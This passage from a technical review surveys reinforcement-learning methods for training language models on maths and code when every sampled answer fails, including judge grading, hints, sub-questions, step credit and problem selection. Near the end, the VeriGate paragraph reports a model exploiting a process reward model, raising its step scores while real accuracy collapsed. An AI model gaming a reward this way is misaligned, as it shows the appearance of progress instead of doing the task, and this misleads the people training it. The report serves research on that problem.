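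A gain of five points on the larger model is substantial, especially since resampling didn't match it even with several times as many samples. It is unclear how much of the gain came from all-wrong groups, because RL-ZVP also rewards groups in which every response is right, and those become common as training succeeds. Together, the two kinds of group made up about 30% to 99% of each batch.

### Grading failures by their first mistake

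A judge that reads the solutions can add real information. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, give a language model the failed response and a reference solution, and ask it to find the first wrong step. The method (SGPO, called Spectral Policy Optimization in an earlier version) then scores the failure by the share of steps before that mistake:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−β(share − γ)))

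With β = 10 and γ = 0.5, solutions that go wrong after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their steps score 0.05, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.95. If these four make up a group, GRPO gives them advantages of −1.26, −0.64, +0.64 and +1.26. Training then encourages the whole of the solution that stayed correct longest, including the mistake that made it fail.

Chen and colleagues tested whether all-wrong groups are useful by training only on them. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct improved from 64.2% to 69.5% on AMC23 and from 17.1% to 20.4% on AIME24, two sets of competition problems, while its scores on two other tests barely changed. Training only on right answers gave 66.9% on AMC23 and 18.8% on AIME24. So a model can learn from graded failures, at least when it is already fairly capable.

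The gains were smaller in ordinary training, where the judge graded only all-wrong groups, and only during the first three of 12 passes through the data. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 63.7% over nine maths benchmarks with GRPO and between 64.9% and 66.2% with SGPO, depending on the judge. Four other models gained 0.7 to 1.0 points. Steps that used the judge took about 10% longer.

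The grades don't help if every solution goes wrong at the start, because the scores are then equal again. They can also mislead when the judge is wrong about where the error occurs, or when a solution takes many correct steps in an approach that can't succeed, like the slow program that passed 84% of its tests.

### Sub-questions and hints

Developers can also change the prompt until the model succeeds at something. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, have a teacher model break each problem into a chain of smaller questions with checkable answers. If fewer than half of the eight responses to the original problem are right, the model tries again with the sub-questions in its prompt but not their answers. Its reward is

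0.5 × (share of sub-questions answered correctly before the first mistake) + 0.5 × (1 if every answer, including the final one, is right, otherwise 0)

If a problem has four sub-questions, a response that gets the first two right and the third wrong earns 0.25, even if it guesses the fourth correctly. Two failed responses can therefore get different scores if one solved more of the prerequisites.

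Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,400 competition problems and tested it without sub-questions. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 55.8% with GRPO and 65.9% with this method. Accuracy fell to 56.9% when they dropped the sub-questions but kept the rest of the procedure, and to 58.5% when they used sub-questions for every problem, including those the model could already solve. So most of the gain depends on using sub-questions and on limiting them to problems where the model struggles.

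A ten-point gain is much larger than the gains from grading failed responses, but the method also brings in much more outside knowledge, because the chain of sub-questions outlines a solution. A model can learn to follow outlines without learning to produce them, and a response that solves the problem another way loses credit if it misses a sub-answer. Since the method also applies to groups with up to three right answers, not all of the gain comes from all-wrong groups.

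SAGE, a method from Liao and colleagues, uses a reference solution but no teacher model. When every sample in a group fails, the model reads the reference solution and writes itself a short hint, such as a plan. It then attempts the problem again with the hint. If all attempts still fail, it writes a more detailed hint, up to three levels. The reward stays all-or-nothing, and the model gets no hints at test time.

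A hint ideally raises the success probability to about one half, where a group is most likely to contain both right and wrong responses. If the hint is too strong, every response is right and the group is uniform again. The right strength changes as the model improves, so SAGE has the current model write new hints during training. On 4,500 problems that the model had never solved, these new hints did better than hints written once at the start.

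Across six maths benchmarks, SAGE beat GRPO by 2.0 points on Llama-3.2-3B, 1.2 on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3 on Qwen3-4B. For Llama, the share of problems never solved during training fell from 40% to 30%. But SAGE took 2.3 times as long as GRPO, and Liao and colleagues didn't give GRPO the extra time. A faster version, which sets hint strength from the previous pass through the data, took 1.2 times as long as GRPO and gained between 0.2 and 1.1 points.

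More help can make results worse. Training with hints from GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, did slightly worse than GRPO without hints on all three models. Another method guarantees a success in each group by adding a complete correct solution from DeepSeek-R1. It lowered Llama's average from 17.8% before training to 14.7%, probably because the solutions were too unlike anything the model would write. SAGE's own text is closer to what the model can already do.

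### When a warm-up can unlock a task

Failed programs can also be ranked by their test results, without a judge or a reference solution. A program can pass some of its tests even if no program ever passes them all. VinePPO, by contrast, gives zero credit when no attempt ever succeeds, because its credit depends on eventual success.

That difference is why a pass-rate warm-up made learning possible on Sun and colleagues' puzzles, where the strict reward alone had achieved nothing. Li and colleagues' warm-up brought no final gain because their models already had successes to reinforce.

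The training data also differed. Li and colleagues used thousands of varied problems, while Sun and colleagues used 742 puzzles from a single family. A small skill learned on one of these puzzles, such as writing a valid program in the invented language, applies to all the others, and such gains can add up over many updates.

A warm-up therefore seems worth trying when the strict reward has been zero for a long time and the problems have much in common. A rising pass rate alone doesn't show that the warm-up is working, because the pass rate also rose slightly on the harder puzzles that the model never solved.

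Sun and colleagues shortened the long wait between the warm-up and the jump in success by storing successful solutions and adding up to three of them to later groups for the same puzzle. However, the model then took longer to reach its final level. Showing the model which tests it had failed also shortened the wait, but made training less stable.

### Fewer all-wrong problems and better models

If all-wrong groups waste training, runs with more of them should produce worse models. Zhang and colleagues compared two variants of GRPO at a series of checkpoints and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every sample failed and relative test performance.

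This doesn't show that the all-wrong problems caused the worse performance. A better model solves more training problems and more test problems, so the two measures would move together even if all-wrong groups did no harm.

To measure performance, Zhang and colleagues divided both variants' test scores at each checkpoint by the higher of the two, so the better variant always got exactly 1. The correlation therefore largely reflects the difference between the two training methods, and anything else that made one of them better could produce it. Successive checkpoints of one run also resemble each other, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of separate runs.

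Testing for a causal effect requires changing the share of all-wrong problems while keeping the rest of training the same. Zhang and colleagues' method, AERO, partly meets this requirement. It begins with eight samples per problem and gives each all-wrong problem two more at a time until one succeeds or the sampling budget runs out. This raised the share of problems with at least one success by 26%. AERO matched or slightly exceeded GRPO's test scores with about 48% less computation. But it also trains on far fewer responses per problem, which accounts for much of the reduction in computation and could have lowered the scores, so the effect of finding successes on all-wrong problems remains unknown.

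## Credit for single steps of a maths solution, and what it costs

Suppose a model sets up a word problem correctly, solves two equations and then writes 7 × 8 = 54 in the last line. The all-or-nothing reward is 0. If other solutions in the group succeeded, GRPO makes every step of this one less likely, including the correct ones. A biography with one wrong claim has the same problem, but the steps of a solution build on each other, so a step can be true without helping to reach the answer.

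Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 failed solutions and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the correct beginning made up 34% of the solution. On 8 of 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, their model failed all 32 attempts but found the right answer at least once when it continued from the correct beginning of a failed attempt. However, it tried 32 continuations from each beginning, so it had far more tries than the original 32.

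In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 334 olympiad-level problems that it had failed 128 times. The model solved 40 of the problems when given 32 fresh attempts at each, but only 31 when given 32 attempts to continue from the correct beginning of a failed solution. A correct beginning is therefore not always worth rewarding, and a better test is whether it raises the chance of success.

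### Measuring what a step is worth

A process reward scores the steps of a solution, either alongside its final answer or instead of it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as a sum,

R = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T

where r_t is the score of step t, given the steps before it. People can supply the scores, as they did for PRM800K, a collection of 800,000 labelled steps. A process reward model, trained on such labels, can score new solutions.

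If the training data includes worked solutions, a program can check the steps. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, rewarded Qwen2.5-0.5B for the share of its steps that matched the reference calculations on GSM8K. It reached 63.7% accuracy, compared with 53.8% when only the final answer counted. But on a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of its solutions had sound reasoning throughout, compared with 40% for the model rewarded only for final answers. A reward with one tenth of the weight on steps gave 49.3% accuracy, worse than either reward alone, so some of these gaps may be noise. The step reward still gives the whole solution one score, so GRPO treats all its steps alike.

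The Monte-Carlo reward, like VinePPO, one of the methods that failed on the hard star-shaped graphs, uses continuations to assign credit to steps and needs no labelled steps. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a version that divides each solution into six segments with five cuts. The model writes four continuations from each cut, and the share that reach the right answer is the value at that cut. Each segment's credit is the change in value from its start to its end, and is added to the solution's ordinary advantage.

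Suppose half the solutions in a group are right, so the starting value is 0.5 and each wrong solution has an advantage of −1. One of the wrong solutions goes well until its fifth segment:

| Segment | Right continuations from its end | Value at its end | Credit | Credit plus advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0 | −1.00 |
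| 4 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 5 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −1.75 |
| 6 | – (wrong answer) | 0 | −0.25 | −1.25 |

The fifth segment, which contains the mistake, gets the strongest push towards lower probability. The two helpful segments get a weaker push in the same direction. VinePPO would instead make those two segments more likely, because it uses the credit alone as the advantage.

The continuations add a lot of text to generate. If the five cuts are evenly spaced, a continuation from the first covers the remaining five sixths of the solution, one from the second covers four sixths, and so on. One continuation per cut adds up to 5/6 + 4/6 + 3/6 + 2/6 + 1/6 = 2.5 solutions' worth of text, and four per cut add up to ten. Continuations then make up ten elevenths of all generated tokens, or 91%, which is the share Singh and colleagues measured. The original VinePPO generates nine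 continuations at every step, which adds about 85 solutions' worth of text for a 20-step solution.

### Equal updates, equal tokens and equal time

Singh and colleagues did 1,668 training runs on six Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They wrote down each experiment's main comparisons before running it. The training problems came from MATH and had numeric answers, and each update used eight problems with eight solutions each. Accuracy is the share of sampled solutions to 200 test problems that were correct.

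In the first experiment, on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the Monte-Carlo reward led ordinary GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates. With the same number of generated tokens, it trailed by 14.3 points, because it had made only 50 updates while GRPO had made 584. A repeat with twelve new random seeds also tried fewer continuations:

| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens spent on them | Updates within the token budget | Gap to GRPO at equal updates | At equal tokens | At equal training time |
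|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91% | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 | 83% | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | 70% | 163 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

The gap is smaller at equal training time because the model generates the continuations but never trains on them. Generating text in large batches takes less time per token than training on it. Using a full token budget took 0.14 hours with four continuations per cut and 0.43 hours with GRPO.

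Sampling one continuation per cut worked about as well per update as sampling four. According to *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026), too few continuations can make credit for single tokens worse than a plain outcome reward. But with six long segments, the randomness of the continuations added little to the noise in the update.

The 14-point gap probably overstates the usual loss. Solutions could be at most 380 tokens long, and at the start 73% of them reached that limit. Much of the early progress must have come from learning to finish in time, which favours whichever method makes more updates. With a limit of 768 tokens, the gap at equal tokens shrank to 6.6 points. On three Qwen3 models with the same longer limit, it was between 8 and 10 points.

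The equal-time comparisons in the table also stop early, when the Monte-Carlo run has used up its tokens. Singh and colleagues ran another experiment with the longer limit, training each variant for as long as GRPO needed to use its whole token budget. The variant with four continuations per cut still trailed GRPO by 3.3 points. The variant with one continuation trailed by 1.1, but the uncertainty range was −2.8 to +0.5, so it may have been level. A variant that also trained on the continuations did worst, at −5.2, because its updates became so slow.

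They also tried predicting the values with a simple regression on the model's internal activations, which needs no continuations. With the same number of tokens, one form of this reward scored 0.4 points below GRPO and the other 0.7 above. Fitting the regression increased training time by almost a quarter, and with the same training time both forms scored below GRPO, by 1.2 and 0.7 points.

Even the lead at equal updates depends on the settings. In separate runs with a learning rate ten times as high, a small weight on the Monte-Carlo reward changed the score by at most three points, and a large weight lowered it by 12.4 points. An earlier test on single updates had shown that the reward pushed the model in nearly the right direction. This mismatch is a reason for caution about any one-update test, including the one that found the pass rate for code to be of little use.

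### Spending the effort on choosing problems

The other half of the study kept the all-or-nothing reward and changed which problems the model trained on. For each update, the system drew 24 candidate problems, had the model read each one, and used the model's internal activations to predict its chance of success. It kept the six problems with predictions closest to one half, where a sampled group is most likely to contain both right and wrong answers, plus two others at random. Reading 24 problems takes far less compute than solving them.

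With the same number of generated tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B and by 0.8 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. With the same training time, the smaller model improved by 1.0 points and the larger by 0.5. The gains are small, but they come from 54 and 60 pairs of runs, and they also appeared on 1,543 test problems that Singh and colleagues had not used before. Choosing eight of the 24 candidates at random gave no reliable gain. *DAPO*'s dynamic sampling, which generates whole groups before discarding the uniform ones, lowered accuracy by 1.8 points at equal tokens on two Qwen3 models.

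The obvious explanation is that selection produces more mixed groups. It did, by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting with the usual learning rate, but accuracy rose in only some of them, and not where the share of mixed groups rose most. The average difficulty of the candidates was a better guide:

| Model and problems | Average predicted success of the candidates | Change in accuracy from selection |
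|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, hardest level | 0.39 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, levels 3–5 | 0.40 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, levels 3–5 | 0.42 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, levels 3–5 | 0.42 | +0.4 (not significant) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, levels 3–5 | 0.68 | −0.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3-0.6B, levels 1–2 | 0.79 | −0.5 (not significant) |

Choosing candidates near one half adds mixed groups, but this seems to help only when the candidates are mostly too hard. In that case, the rule makes the training problems easier and avoids all-wrong groups. When the candidates are mostly easy, it makes the training problems harder and avoids all-right groups.

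The clearest evidence comes from changing the target success rate. On Qwen3-0.6B, choosing problems with predicted success near 0.25 removed the gain, while choosing them near 0.85 gave a gain of 2.4 points. If the problems matched those targets exactly, 90% of groups of eight answers would be mixed, with both right and wrong answers, at 0.25, compared with 73% at 0.85. The target expected to have fewer mixed groups therefore gave the better model, although the two results come from different sets of runs.

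Selection mostly sped up learning. With it, both models reached ordinary GRPO's final accuracy using 78% of the tokens. When Singh and colleagues doubled the training budget on Qwen3-0.6B, selection's lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5. On that model, ordinary GRPO with a doubled learning rate did as well as selection. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a constant doubled rate lowered accuracy, but a rate that started at double and fell steadily to zero came within half a point of selection.

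### Where credit for steps does help

All of these runs used small models and short solutions, and step credit may be worth more on longer solutions. Liu and colleagues analyse a simplified problem in which each step is a choice and very few paths lead to the answer. They prove that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of steps when only the final answer earns a reward, but roughly in proportion to the number of steps when correct beginnings earn one too. The runs also tested adapted versions of the methods. The original VinePPO experiments, which used models already fine-tuned on the task and a different training recipe, found an advantage over GRPO.

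Step credit also becomes much cheaper if the model doesn't have to write continuations. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO-VPS*, insert the known right answer at the end of each segment and read off the probability that the model gives it. The advantage for a segment is

(solution's score − group's average score) + 1.2 × (change in that probability)

In a half-right group, each segment of a wrong solution starts with a score of −0.5. If a segment raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.7, it gets −0.5 + 0.6 = +0.1. If the next segment lowers the probability to 0.1, it gets −0.5 − 0.72 = −1.22. In an all-wrong group, the starting score is zero, but the model can still learn from the changes in probability.

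Adding step credit raised average accuracy over four maths tests from 41.0% with GRPO to 43.6% on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and from 51.2% to 52.3% on the 7B model. Solutions became 11% shorter on the smaller model and 14% shorter on the larger. Most of the smaller model's gain came from AMC23, a small test, and its AIME score fell. The method requires a known final answer and works only alongside the ordinary final-answer score. On MATH, the smaller model reached 72.0% with both signals, 68.8% with the final-answer score alone and 50.1% with step credit alone. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the main results at equal training time or retune GRPO's learning rate, which could account for a gain of this size.

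A trained process reward model can also provide step credit without continuations, but the model in training can exploit it. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with the product of its step scores as the only reward. The step scores rose quickly but the share of right answers hardly moved, and accuracy on GSM8K ended at 31%, compared with 71% under GRPO. Their method uses the step scores only when every solution in a group is wrong. It raised the average over six tests from 24.8% to 27.8%, and from 42.0% to 43.6% on a 7B model. The published gains are larger, at about 20% and 12%, because they average relative improvements, so a rise from 6.67% to 10% on AIME counts as 50%. Restricting the scores to all-wrong groups mattered most, since even one combined step score per solution gave 26.7% with that restriction.

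Yang and colleagues use step credit before reinforcement learning begins. The model compares its failed solution with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a replacement. Replacing that step raised the success rate of continuations from 0.07% to 1.56%. They then fine-tuned the model on the correct beginnings and the replacements, and continued with ordinary GRPO and an all-or-nothing reward. Average scores on four olympiad-level tests were 34.9 with this preparation and 32.0 without it. The training problems were so hard that at the start, over 80% of groups contained no right answers. The preparation still needed 32 continuations per replacement to check that it could lead to a right answer, but these were run only once rather than at every update.
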